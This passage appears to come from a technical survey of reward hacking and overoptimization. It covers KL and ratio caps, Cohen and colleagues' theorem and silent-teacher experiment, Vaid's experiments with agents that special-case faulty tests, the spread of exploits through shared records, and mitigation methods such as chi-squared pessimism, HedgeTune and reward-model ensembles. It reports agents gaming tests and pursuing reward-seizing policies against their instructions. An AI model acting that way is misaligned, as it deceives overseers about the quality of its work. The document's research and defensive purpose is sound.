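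An engineer who wants a total cap of 4 over ten steps can allow a cap of only 4^(1/10), or about 1.15, at each step. Even best-of-2 exceeds that. A quantilizer could stay within it by discarding the worst 13% of candidates at each step, which does little more than filter out bad steps. An intermediate option is to select once halfway through and once at the end, for a total cap of 16.

### The base model only imitates the people someone trusts

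These caps all compare the optimizer with the base model. But a base model is usually trustworthy only because it imitates trustworthy people. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell ask in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* whether keeping the optimized model close to the imitation also keeps it close to the people. In general it doesn't, because KL divergence, unlike an ordinary distance, has no triangle inequality, so A and C can both be near B and still be far from each other.

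Suppose that the trusted people never delete a user's files, and that the base model does so 1% of the time.

- The people's divergence from the base model is −ln 0.99, or 0.01 nats.
- A fine-tuned model identical to the base model has a divergence of zero from it.
- The fine-tuned model's divergence from the people is infinite, because it sometimes does something that they never do.

Training a model to predict human text reduces KL(human ‖ model), the KL divergence of the human distribution from the model's. This divergence hardly changes when the model gives a small probability to things people never do. A KL penalty then limits how far fine-tuning can move from this base model, including the behavior that people never show.

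### A small cost for simple behavior

The paper's main theorem is about an idealized imitator called *Solomonoff induction*. It gives every computer program that could have produced the people's behavior a prior weight, which halves with each extra bit of program length, and then updates the weights on the data. Its prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

Theorem 1 applies when something happens that has never happened before in the agent's history. From then on, for any level of reward short of the maximum, some policy exceeds that level while staying within a limited KL divergence of the imitator. The limit depends on how many bits it takes to describe the reward function, the new event and the target level of reward, plus a constant for some standard code. The proof goes as follows:

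1. Take any program that imitates the people.
2. Write a variant that behaves identically until the new event and then searches for a high-reward policy and follows it.
3. If the variant is b bits longer, its prior weight is 2^−b times the original's.
4. The event has never occurred, so the two programs have made the same predictions about all the data, and no amount of it has changed the ratio of their weights.
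5. The same holds for every program in the average, so the imitator gives at least 2^−b of its probability to reward-seeking after the event. A policy that always seeks reward then has a divergence of at most b × ln 2 nats.

With b = 20, a KL divergence of at most 13.9 nats is enough for the agent to adopt the new behavior for the rest of its life, even if no trusted person would ever behave that way. A cap on probability ratios constrains the agent better here. If the imitator gives reward-seeking a probability of about one in a million, best-of-16 over whole trajectories raises it to at most about 16 in a million.

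More training data barely helps. Some simple events stop being new, but others always remain. For example, reaching step one billion is a new event that takes very few bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An agent can also imitate the base model exactly until such an event, leaving its whole KL budget for afterwards.

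The theorem shows that such a policy exists, so an ideal optimizer with a large enough budget would get at least as much reward. The result matters for safety if near-maximal reward requires something harmful, such as taking control of the reward signal. Cohen and colleagues consider that plausible for very capable agents, but they assume it here without proving it.

The bound is strongest for an agent that observes its rewards as numbers, since "add up the rewards" is a very short program. A reward model with billions of parameters may have no short description. The theorem's limit could then be millions of nats, which would not help an engineer working with a budget of 10 or 20 nats.

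### The silent teacher

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model without instruction training, played the student and was also the teacher's base model. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier gave the teacher a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply was. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

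The researchers first tried the usual constant penalty per token. Either the agent found a strategy with so much reward that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned anything. They then gave the agent a fixed KL budget for the whole episode and built the network so that it chose how much of the remaining budget to use on each token. Three runs had a budget of 20 nats and four had 10, but the researchers discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent had learned much less than the others.

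The agents learned to send empty messages. An empty teacher message tends to produce an empty reply, which the classifier scores as neutral (0.5). Empty replies are also short, so many of them fit into an episode. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few messages. After that, the transcript showed two people exchanging blank lines, so Mixtral gave a high probability to more of the same. The 20-nat agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies, which again added roughly a one-time amount of KL divergence. The 10-nat agent's KL budget was too small for this switch, and it sent empty messages less reliably.

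GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared transcripts in pairs:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10 nats | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20 nats | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

A KL budget of 10 nats is enough to make something with a base probability of one in 22,000 happen every time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a remark like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If so, the agent was within 10 nats of the base model but further than that from real teachers, which can happen because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality.

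The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is a simple behavior, and the agent could adopt it with little KL divergence from the base model. But the theorem relies on a behavior being simple because it earns the most reward, and silence is simple regardless of its reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic and that both their base model and their fine-tuning were too weak to test the theory directly. They also used only one environment, and its reward for empty replies made silence unusually attractive.

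### Total KL and KL per token

Training logs often report KL divergence per token. For a one-off switch in behavior, this number falls as outputs get longer. A switch that adds 10 nats averages 0.04 nats per token over 256 tokens and 0.001 over 10,000, even though the new behavior lasts for far more text in the longer output. A fixed limit per token also allows more total divergence in longer outputs. At 0.04 nats per token, the limit for an output of 10,000 tokens is 400 nats, enough for 40 such switches.

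Cohen and colleagues tested this by retraining the agents on 512-token episodes with the same total KL budgets, which halved the KL per token. Empty messages were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. The researchers conclude that developers should think in terms of total KL.

A fixed total KL budget is hard to use, however, because genuine improvement is often spread over the whole output. Raising the share of good steps from 50% to 60% adds 0.02 nats of KL per step if the steps are independent, or 20 nats over 1,000 steps, which is the larger of the two budgets in the experiment. The KL from a one-off switch to simple, unwanted behavior doesn't grow with length, so on long tasks a budget that allows ordinary improvement is also large enough to allow the switch. Logging the running total along each output helps to distinguish the two, because a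 switch shows up as a few tokens with high KL followed by a long stretch with low KL.

### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose changing the base model. Their *pessimistic imitator* keeps a set of models that are plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose three plausible models give an ordinary command probabilities of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.25, and give deleting the user's files probabilities of 0.01, 0.002 and 0. The imitator then gives the command a probability of 0.25 and the deletion a probability of 0. Across all actions, these minimums add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator requests help from a person.

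If the set includes an accurate model of the trusted people, the imitator never gives an action more probability than they would. Any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is then within 10 nats of the people. The imitator gives zero probability to any action the people would never take, so no policy with a finite KL budget can take it. Similarly, best-of-n sampling from the imitator would take an action with at most n times the probability that the people would.

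In theory, requests for help become rarer over time, but nobody has a tractable way to build such an imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a step towards one, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, since the same possibility could be missing from every model in the ensemble.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, put the pessimism into the agent's expectations instead. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that a very large negative reward is possible. Once it has learned to expect steady high rewards, it has little to gain and a lot to lose, by its own estimate, from trying an unfamiliar plan. If its expected reward drops below a threshold, a trusted mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, and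 that its own optimizing policy is never the first to trigger any sufficiently simple kind of event. This agent is also a variant of an incomputable ideal, so it too can guide design but can't be run.

In an online discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that the approach stops working once people want an AI to do things they couldn't do themselves. People can recognize a cure for malaria even if every step towards it looks strange, so their judgments of results may apply to more tasks than examples of their behavior do. Cohen and colleagues partly agree. They aim for performance that is "decently-superhuman" and not catastrophic, and say that avoiding radically inhuman behavior could hold back a more capable system.

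### When the base rate depends on context

Even with a perfect cap, an engineer has to know the base model's exploit rate, because the cap multiplies it. Earlier sections treated this rate as fixed for each prompt. For agents, a single sentence of context can change it, as *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents.

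The agents worked on programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions forbade special-casing the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. Most experiments used the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, it cheated 7% of the time. With one added sentence saying that the system labels code as accepted if it passes the visible tests, it cheated in 30 of 68 cases (44%). Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted exploit in a shared record, 94% cheated.

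These rates are enough to calculate what best-of-n or a KL penalty would do if exploits always scored highest, though Vaid tested neither. The last column assumes a KL penalty with beta equal to half the exploits' lead in reward.

| Context | Base exploit rate | Limit for best-of-4 | Best-of-4 | Tilted distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% | 28% | 25% | 36% |
| One added sentence | 44% | none | 90% | 85% |
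| Accepted exploit in view | 94% | none | over 99.9% | 99% |

The bound still holds in every row, though only trivially in the last two, where four times the base rate is above 100%. But an engineer who measured a 7% exploit rate on isolated tasks and promised at most 28% would be badly wrong about a team with a shared record. Changing the context alone raised the exploit rate 13-fold, while best-of-10 in a fixed context could have raised it at most 10-fold.

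A KL penalty does not detect this, because it compares the fine-tuned model with the base model *in the same context*. In a context where the base model already cheats 94% of the time, the fine-tuned model can cheat just as often with a KL divergence of zero.

The size of the effect varies a lot between models. In a later experiment, adding one accepted exploit to the record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when the record included an accepted exploit, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

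Rejecting exploits did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer that read the submissions approved only one of 172 exploits, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the exploit in the record still cheated. The record seems to both suggest that cheating is allowed and show agents how to do it. The added sentence raised cheating without showing agents how to cheat, while an anonymous snippet with a working exploit raised it from 4 of 60 agents to 12 of 60. Keeping rejected exploits out of the shared record might therefore help, though Vaid did not test this.

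All these tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first exploit in most of the experiments. But an exploit has also spread without being planted. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, an agent in a group working on mathematical proofs found that it could redefine a theorem's symbols to make the statement trivially true. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the trick, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. In another case, some agents found a message board with exploits, but Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that those agents were probably already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments avoid that problem because the experimenter decided which agents saw an exploit.

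Context can also matter for a single agent. Che and Wu (2026) found in *Greed Is Learned* that reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue a score or balance displayed in its context, even when this hurts its performance on the real task, and even in domains it hadn't trained on. A base rate measured with the display hidden would not reflect this behavior.

Context dependence also makes repeated selection riskier. If tasks are separate, best-of-4 on each one causes at most four times the base model's total harm. This limit fails if one accepted exploit makes the next more likely. Suppose the base model cheats on one task in 1,000 until its first exploit and on 30% of tasks after that. Over ten tasks, it produces 0.023 exploits on average. If exploits always score highest, best-of-4 produces 0.174, more than seven times as many.

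Starting each task afresh removes much of this effect. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen an accepted exploit cheated on 70% of second problems within the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes.

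## Selection rules that resist exploits better

In plain best-of-n, n sets both how many outputs the model generates and how strongly selection favors high scores, so using more computing power also leads to more exploits. Several newer methods separate the two. Some use a sample of true scores to find the right selection strength, and others change the penalty for drift or the score itself.

### Soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson

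Soft best-of-n draws n outputs and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(proxy reward / beta). At a very high beta, it picks evenly from the batch, which is equivalent to sampling from the base model. As beta approaches zero, it becomes ordinary best-of-n.

With enough draws, soft best-of-n comes close to the tilted distribution for the same beta, so an engineer can preview the effect of a KL penalty before training. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that for rewards between 0 and 1, the tilted distribution's KL divergence from the soft best-of-n distribution is at most sinh²(1/(2 × beta))/n. Guaranteeing 0.1 nats or less takes about 370 draws at beta = 0.2 and about 55,000 at beta = 0.1, so previewing stronger optimization takes many more draws.

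Beta also limits the ratio cap. An output with the maximum reward of 1 competes with n − 1 others that score at least 0, so its chance of selection is at most 1/(1 + (n − 1) × exp(−1/beta)). Multiplying by n gives the cap:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × exp(−1/beta)).

Aminian and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the base model is at most the logarithm of this quantity. With n = 100, the quantity is 60 at beta = 0.2 and 6.9 at beta = 0.5, compared with 100 for plain best-of-n. It never exceeds exp(1/beta), which is 7.4 at beta = 0.5, however large n gets.

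Best-of-Poisson randomizes the number of draws instead. It picks a number k from a Poisson distribution with mean μ and runs best-of-(k + 1). Averaging the best-of-n density over k gives

(μu + 1) × exp(μ(u − 1))

at proxy percentile u. This is highest at u = 1, where it equals μ + 1, so the ratio cap is the average number of draws. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, which introduced the method, shows that at the same mean percentile its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the optimum. Plain best-of-n is already nearly that good, so the main benefit is that μ can take any value, while n has to be a whole number.

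### HedgeTune

None of these rules says how strong the selection should be. HedgeTune, from the same paper, finds out from a sample of outputs that have both a proxy score and a true score:

1. Convert each proxy score to a percentile u.
2. Write the expected true reward as a function of the setting (n, μ or beta).
3. Find the setting at which its slope is zero.

For best-of-n, the slope of expected true reward is zero when the average of r(u) × (1 + n ln u) × u^(n−1) over all percentiles is zero, where r(u) is the true reward at percentile u. The factor 1 + n ln u is positive above a certain percentile (about the 90th for n = 10) and negative below it, so at the turning point the contributions from the two sides cancel. For soft best-of-n, the slope is zero when proxy and true reward are uncorrelated, on average, within a batch weighted by the selection probabilities.

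The main test used the 60,000 answers mentioned earlier. When the proxy was wrong only on its top 5% of outputs, soft best-of-n with the best temperature got about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n once n reached about 50. At n = 50, plain best-of-n picks from that top 5% in 92% of cases, so the baseline in this comparison is already over-optimizing the proxy.

Most of the gain comes from calibration. If the scores are percentiles, randomizing the choice gains little over best-of-n with a well-chosen n. At a mean percentile of 0.95, the tilted distribution and best-of-19 differ in less than 2% of their probability, so the average of a true reward between 0 and 1 differs by less than 0.02 between them.

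Aminian and colleagues found a similar pattern using a 1-billion-parameter model, up to 256 draws per prompt, and a language model to judge harmlessness. When the reward model was weak, plain best-of-n got worse at large n, and softer selection reduced the decline. There was little decline to reduce when the reward model was strong.

HedgeTune's main limitation is that it needs true scores. Its inventors suggest getting them from a language-model judge or a reward model that takes too much compute for routine use. In their more realistic test, a gold reward model had scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, far more than people could grade. A small sample can miss exploits entirely. If 1% of outputs are exploits, 100 graded outputs contain none 37% of the time, and HedgeTune would then make selection stronger than it should be.

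A zero slope can also mark a trough or a minor peak, because the theorem guaranteeing a single turning point is false as stated. The batch estimator from *WebGPT* shows the whole curve using the same paired scores, so that curve is worth plotting before trusting HedgeTune's answer. If true reward falls from the start, the best setting is the base model.

### Why a chi-squared penalty controls proxy error

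An engineer without true scores can still change how the optimizer measures drift. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio π(y)/P(y) over the new model's outputs. The *chi-squared divergence* averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. An output that becomes a thousand times more likely counts as 1,000 in this average, instead of 6.9.

This lets us bound the proxy's error using its average error on base-model outputs. Let e(y) be the size of the error on output y, and let ε² be the average of e² under the base model.

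1. The new model's average error equals the base-model average of (π/P) × e.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of the base-model average of (π/P)², times ε.
3. The base-model average of (π/P)² is 1 + chi-squared, so the average error is at most ε × √(1 + chi-squared).

For any positive beta, this bound is in turn at most (beta/2) × (1 + chi-squared) + ε²/(2 × beta). Subtracting it from the proxy reward gives

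true reward ≥ proxy reward − (beta/2) × chi-squared − beta/2 − ε²/(2 × beta).

The last two terms are the same for every policy, so training on the proxy reward minus beta/2 times chi-squared maximizes a guaranteed minimum for the true reward. This approach is called *pessimism* because it judges each policy by the worst true reward consistent with what is known.

A similar bound for KL regularization replaces ε² with the base-model average of exp(error/beta), which rare errors can dominate. At beta = 0.05, an error of 1 contributes e^20, or about 485 million, so even a one-in-a-million exploit makes the bound useless. This can happen even when the mean squared error is small.

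The next table shows the highest exploit rate each kind of limit allows. Each limit is set to its value for a 0.1-quantilizer: a KL divergence of 2.30 nats, a chi-squared divergence of 9 and a ratio cap of 10.

| Base probability of an exploit | KL limit | Chi-squared limit | Ratio cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 64% | 31% | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 32% | 3.0% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 20% | 0.3% | 0.001% |

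When exploits become 100 times rarer in the base distribution, the upper limit on how often they are selected falls about tenfold under a chi-squared constraint, a hundredfold under a ratio cap, and hardly at all under a KL constraint.

The optimal policy also multiplies each output's probability by (reward − λ)/beta, or by zero if that is negative, instead of by exp(reward/beta), with λ chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the simplified coding example, the exploit share is 3.0% at beta = 0.2, 5.0% at 0.1 and 8.9% at 0.05, compared with 6.9%, 36% and 97% with a KL penalty. The two betas aren't in the same units, but setting beta too low clearly does less harm with the chi-squared penalty.

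### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues built a sampling method, InferenceTimePessimism, that applies this penalty without training:

1. Draw N outputs and score them.
2. Find the λ at which the average of max(0, (reward − λ)/beta) over the batch is 1.
3. Draw a second batch and go through it in order. Accept each output with probability proportional to its weight, max(0, (reward − λ)/beta), and return the first one accepted.
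4. If none is accepted, return one more draw from the base model.

Suppose four outputs score 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and beta is 0.2. Then λ = 0.4 and the weights are 0, 0.5, 1 and 2.5. If the maximum possible reward is 1, the method's acceptance probabilities for these scores are 0%, 17%, 33% and 83%. Plain best-of-4 would always return the output that scored 0.9.

Let C be the coverage coefficient of a good comparison policy. Up to constants, the method's expected true reward falls short of that policy's by at most

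√C × ε + beta × C + ε²/beta.

The bound doesn't depend on N, provided that N is at least the maximum reward divided by beta, up to a logarithmic factor. Actual performance can still fall as N grows if it started out better than the bound guarantees, but it can't fall below that guarantee. When beta is near ε/√C, all three terms of the bound are about √C × ε, and Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have a substantially smaller bound. The corresponding bound for best-of-n gets worse once n is too large.

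The measured gains were uneven. The table shows the change in Phi-3-Mini's accuracy relative to a single sample, with a tuned beta for InferenceTimePessimism and a fixed n of 8,192 for best-of-n.

| Proxy | Task | InferenceTimePessimism | Best-of-8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | GSM8K | +0.9% | −5.6% |
| ARMO-RM | GSM8K | +12.4% | +13.1% |
| ARMO-RM | MATH | +26.7% | +21.7% |

The chi-squared method avoided the loss with the poor proxy, but many of the other differences were within the margin of error. Answers in these tasks are either right or wrong, and well-tuned best-of-n is already close to optimal for such tasks. Sriraman and Block say that tuned best-of-n mostly matched or beat the chi-squared method on accuracy or compute in those experiments.

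Sriraman and Block also prove that the chi-squared method can do arbitrarily worse on win rate than their own rule, which picks at random from a batch's top fraction. This is partly because the chi-squared method depends on the size of the rewards. If good and bad outputs score only 0.001 apart and beta is 0.1, the method barely changes their relative odds, even if the proxy ranks them perfectly. Picking from the top fraction also has a win-rate guarantee that doesn't decline as the batch grows, and it needs neither λ nor an acceptance step. For comparisons of ordinary chat responses, the top-fraction rule looks like the better first choice.

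*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) had already applied chi-squared regularization during training, in a variant of DPO. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* reimplemented this variant as a baseline. The variant's summaries beat human ones 39.2% of the time, compared with 38.8% for ordinary DPO. On a task of writing positive film reviews, it scored 92.8, compared with 95.0 for ordinary DPO. The theoretical advantage was hard to see at that scale.

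### Correlated proxies

An engineer who doesn't know the proxy's squared error may still be able to estimate how well it correlates with true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a reasonable proxy as one that correlates positively with true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Optimizing such a proxy counts as reward hacking if the resulting policy earns less true reward than the base policy. In one example, a traffic simulator, the proxy is average vehicle speed and the true goal is a short total commute. Higher speeds go with shorter commutes under typical human driving, but the proxy and the true reward may differ by any amount in situations the base policy rarely reaches.

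The correlation, r, determines how much penalty is needed. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy.

1. The proxy equals r × true reward plus a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder averages zero and has variance 1 − r².
2. Under a new policy, the remainder averages at most √((1 − r²) × chi-squared), again by Cauchy–Schwarz.
3. The gain in true reward is therefore at least [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared)]/r.

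For a normally distributed proxy, a 0.1-quantilizer raises the proxy reward by 1.755 standard deviations and has a chi-squared divergence of 9. If the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward is 0.9, the true reward must rise by at least 0.50 standard deviations. If r is 0.8, the guaranteed minimum is slightly below zero, so that correlation isn't enough to justify selecting the top tenth without further evidence. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, gives the corresponding penalty strength as the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²).

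Laidlaw and colleagues measure the divergence between *occupancy measures*, the distributions of states and actions that a policy visits over time. The usual penalty compares only action probabilities. Suppose an agent reads an answer file in its first step and then works normally. Only that first action is unusual, but every later state contains the answers, and an occupancy measure counts all of those states.

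Regularizing occupancy measures gave higher true reward than regularizing actions in all four experiments, which covered traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and a language model trained on human feedback. Chi-squared divergence was less sensitive than KL to the choice of coefficient and often did better. However, regularizing occupancy measures requires training an extra network alongside the policy to estimate the divergence.

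### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar outputs

A penalty on drift treats all unusual outputs alike, including unusually good ones. Yu and colleagues consider the chi-squared method too conservative for this reason. Their method, *caution*, corrects the score of each output instead:

1. Sample ordinary outputs from the base model. They need no labels.
2. Train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on those outputs.
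3. When selecting, measure the network's squared prediction error on each candidate.
4. Subtract a multiple of that error from the proxy reward and return the candidate with the highest result.

The network predicts familiar kinds of text well and strange ones badly, so its error measures how unfamiliar an output is. Computing this error takes two extra forward passes per candidate, which can run in parallel with the scoring.

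Yu and colleagues trained the network only on GSM8K prompts and tested it on three benchmarks. Each cell shows the best accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

| Task | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

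On GSM8K, combining caution with the reward model kept almost all of the peak accuracy, while the reward model alone ended at 71.5%. On BIG-Bench Hard, the combination ended far above the reward model's 1.7% but still lost two fifths of its peak accuracy. Caution alone, which ignores the reward, did better there. The reward model scored wrong answers high enough to outweigh the caution penalty.

Caution alone also scored within a point of the combination on GSM8K, so choosing the most familiar answer accounts for nearly all of the final result. Some of that result may come from avoiding answers with the right number in the wrong format. A simple format check would catch those answers more easily.

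The method wasn't very sensitive to the penalty's weight. Final accuracy on GSM8K was about 80% or 81% at weights from 0.6 to 0.8, but only 72.5% at 0.2. The choice of features mattered more. Predicting the features of a randomly initialized network, a standard technique for detecting novelty, never got final accuracy above 75%. A larger predictor made smaller errors but selected slightly worse answers, because it also predicted the features of unfamiliar outputs well.

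A simpler correction is to cap the reward. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) tested caps on a method that guides each token with a reward model. With strong guidance and no cap, the average reward rose while the share of outputs that GPT-4 judged at least as good as the alternative fell below 40%. A tight cap prevented this. Under best-of-n, all outputs above the cap tie, so the procedure picks among them at random, much like a quantilizer.

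### Ensembles and pessimistic reward models

An older way to find unreliable scores is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared three ways of combining the models' scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. If three models give an output 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the mean is still 0.7, but the lowest score is 0.3. Taking the lowest score prevents overoptimization as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the output.

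An ensemble requires training, storing and running several reward models. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) aims to measure uncertainty with a single trained model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses an ensemble whose members share an encoder but have separate final layers, and takes the lowest score. It also cites evidence that ensembles work better when their members were pretrained separately. Sharing an encoder may therefore reduce both the resources required and the disagreement that makes an ensemble useful.

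Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, combined generative reward models by raising each model's probability to its own power and multiplying the results. They calibrated the powers to resist reward hacking and found that this improved robustness while preserving performance.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* describes PET, which corrects a single reward model through adversarial training. Each round runs best-of-n against the current reward model and lowers the selected outputs' scores relative to those of ordinary outputs. A second term in the loss keeps the model's predictions consistent with the human preference data, which prevents training from lowering every score. In effect, training reduces high scores that the data don't support.

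The researchers tested PET with 1-billion-parameter Pythia models on summarization. A language model compared the results with human summaries.

| Training | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward, KL penalty | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| PPO, ordinary reward, no penalty | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| PPO, pessimistic reward, KL penalty | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| PPO, pessimistic reward, no penalty | 40.8% | 114.0 |

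They conclude that a pessimistic reward makes the KL penalty unnecessary. The experiment supports this for one small model and task, but its best result beat ordinary PPO with a penalty by only 0.6 points. PET helped best-of-64 more, raising its win rate from 32.0% to 39.2%. At 114 nats from the base model, the KL distance no longer guarantees anything, so all the protection has to come from the reward model. The supporting theorem also assumes that the preference data cover the policies in question.

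### Exploits that are common and look typical

Most of these methods assume that an unfamiliar output is more likely to be an exploit. That assumption may not hold if, for example, 10% of the base model's programs special-case the tests, the people who labeled the reward model's training data missed this, and the reward model doesn't detect it.

The chi-squared penalty gives little protection when 10% of outputs are exploits, because raising that share to 100% takes a divergence of only 9. In the simplified coding example with this higher base rate, the exploit share at beta = 0.1 is 46%. Caution could make the problem worse, because a tenth of the network's training outputs are exploits and it learns to predict them. These exploits are lookup tables, which resemble one another more than real algorithms do, so the network may score them as more familiar than honest programs and favor them.

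Ensembles fail if every member learned from the same mistaken labels, because the members all overrate the exploit and agree about it. PET has the same weakness. If labelers preferred the exploits, the term that keeps the reward model consistent with their preferences also keeps the exploits' scores high.

HedgeTune can detect exploits if its true scores come from a person or system that can recognize them, but it can only adjust the strength of selection. If 10% of outputs are exploits that are worth nothing but outrank everything else, and honest outputs are spread evenly in quality, the best n is 3, which still returns an exploit 27% of the time.

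Reducing that rate without giving up selection requires information about what the exploit looks like. A check that catches nine in ten exploits and passes every honest program reduces exploits from 10% of all outputs to 1.1% of those that remain. Best-of-10 then returns an exploit 10.5% of the time instead of 65%. The outputs graded for HedgeTune are a good place to look for patterns to use in such a check. Removing the recognized exploits from caution's training set might also make the remaining ones stand out, though Yu and colleagues didn't test this.
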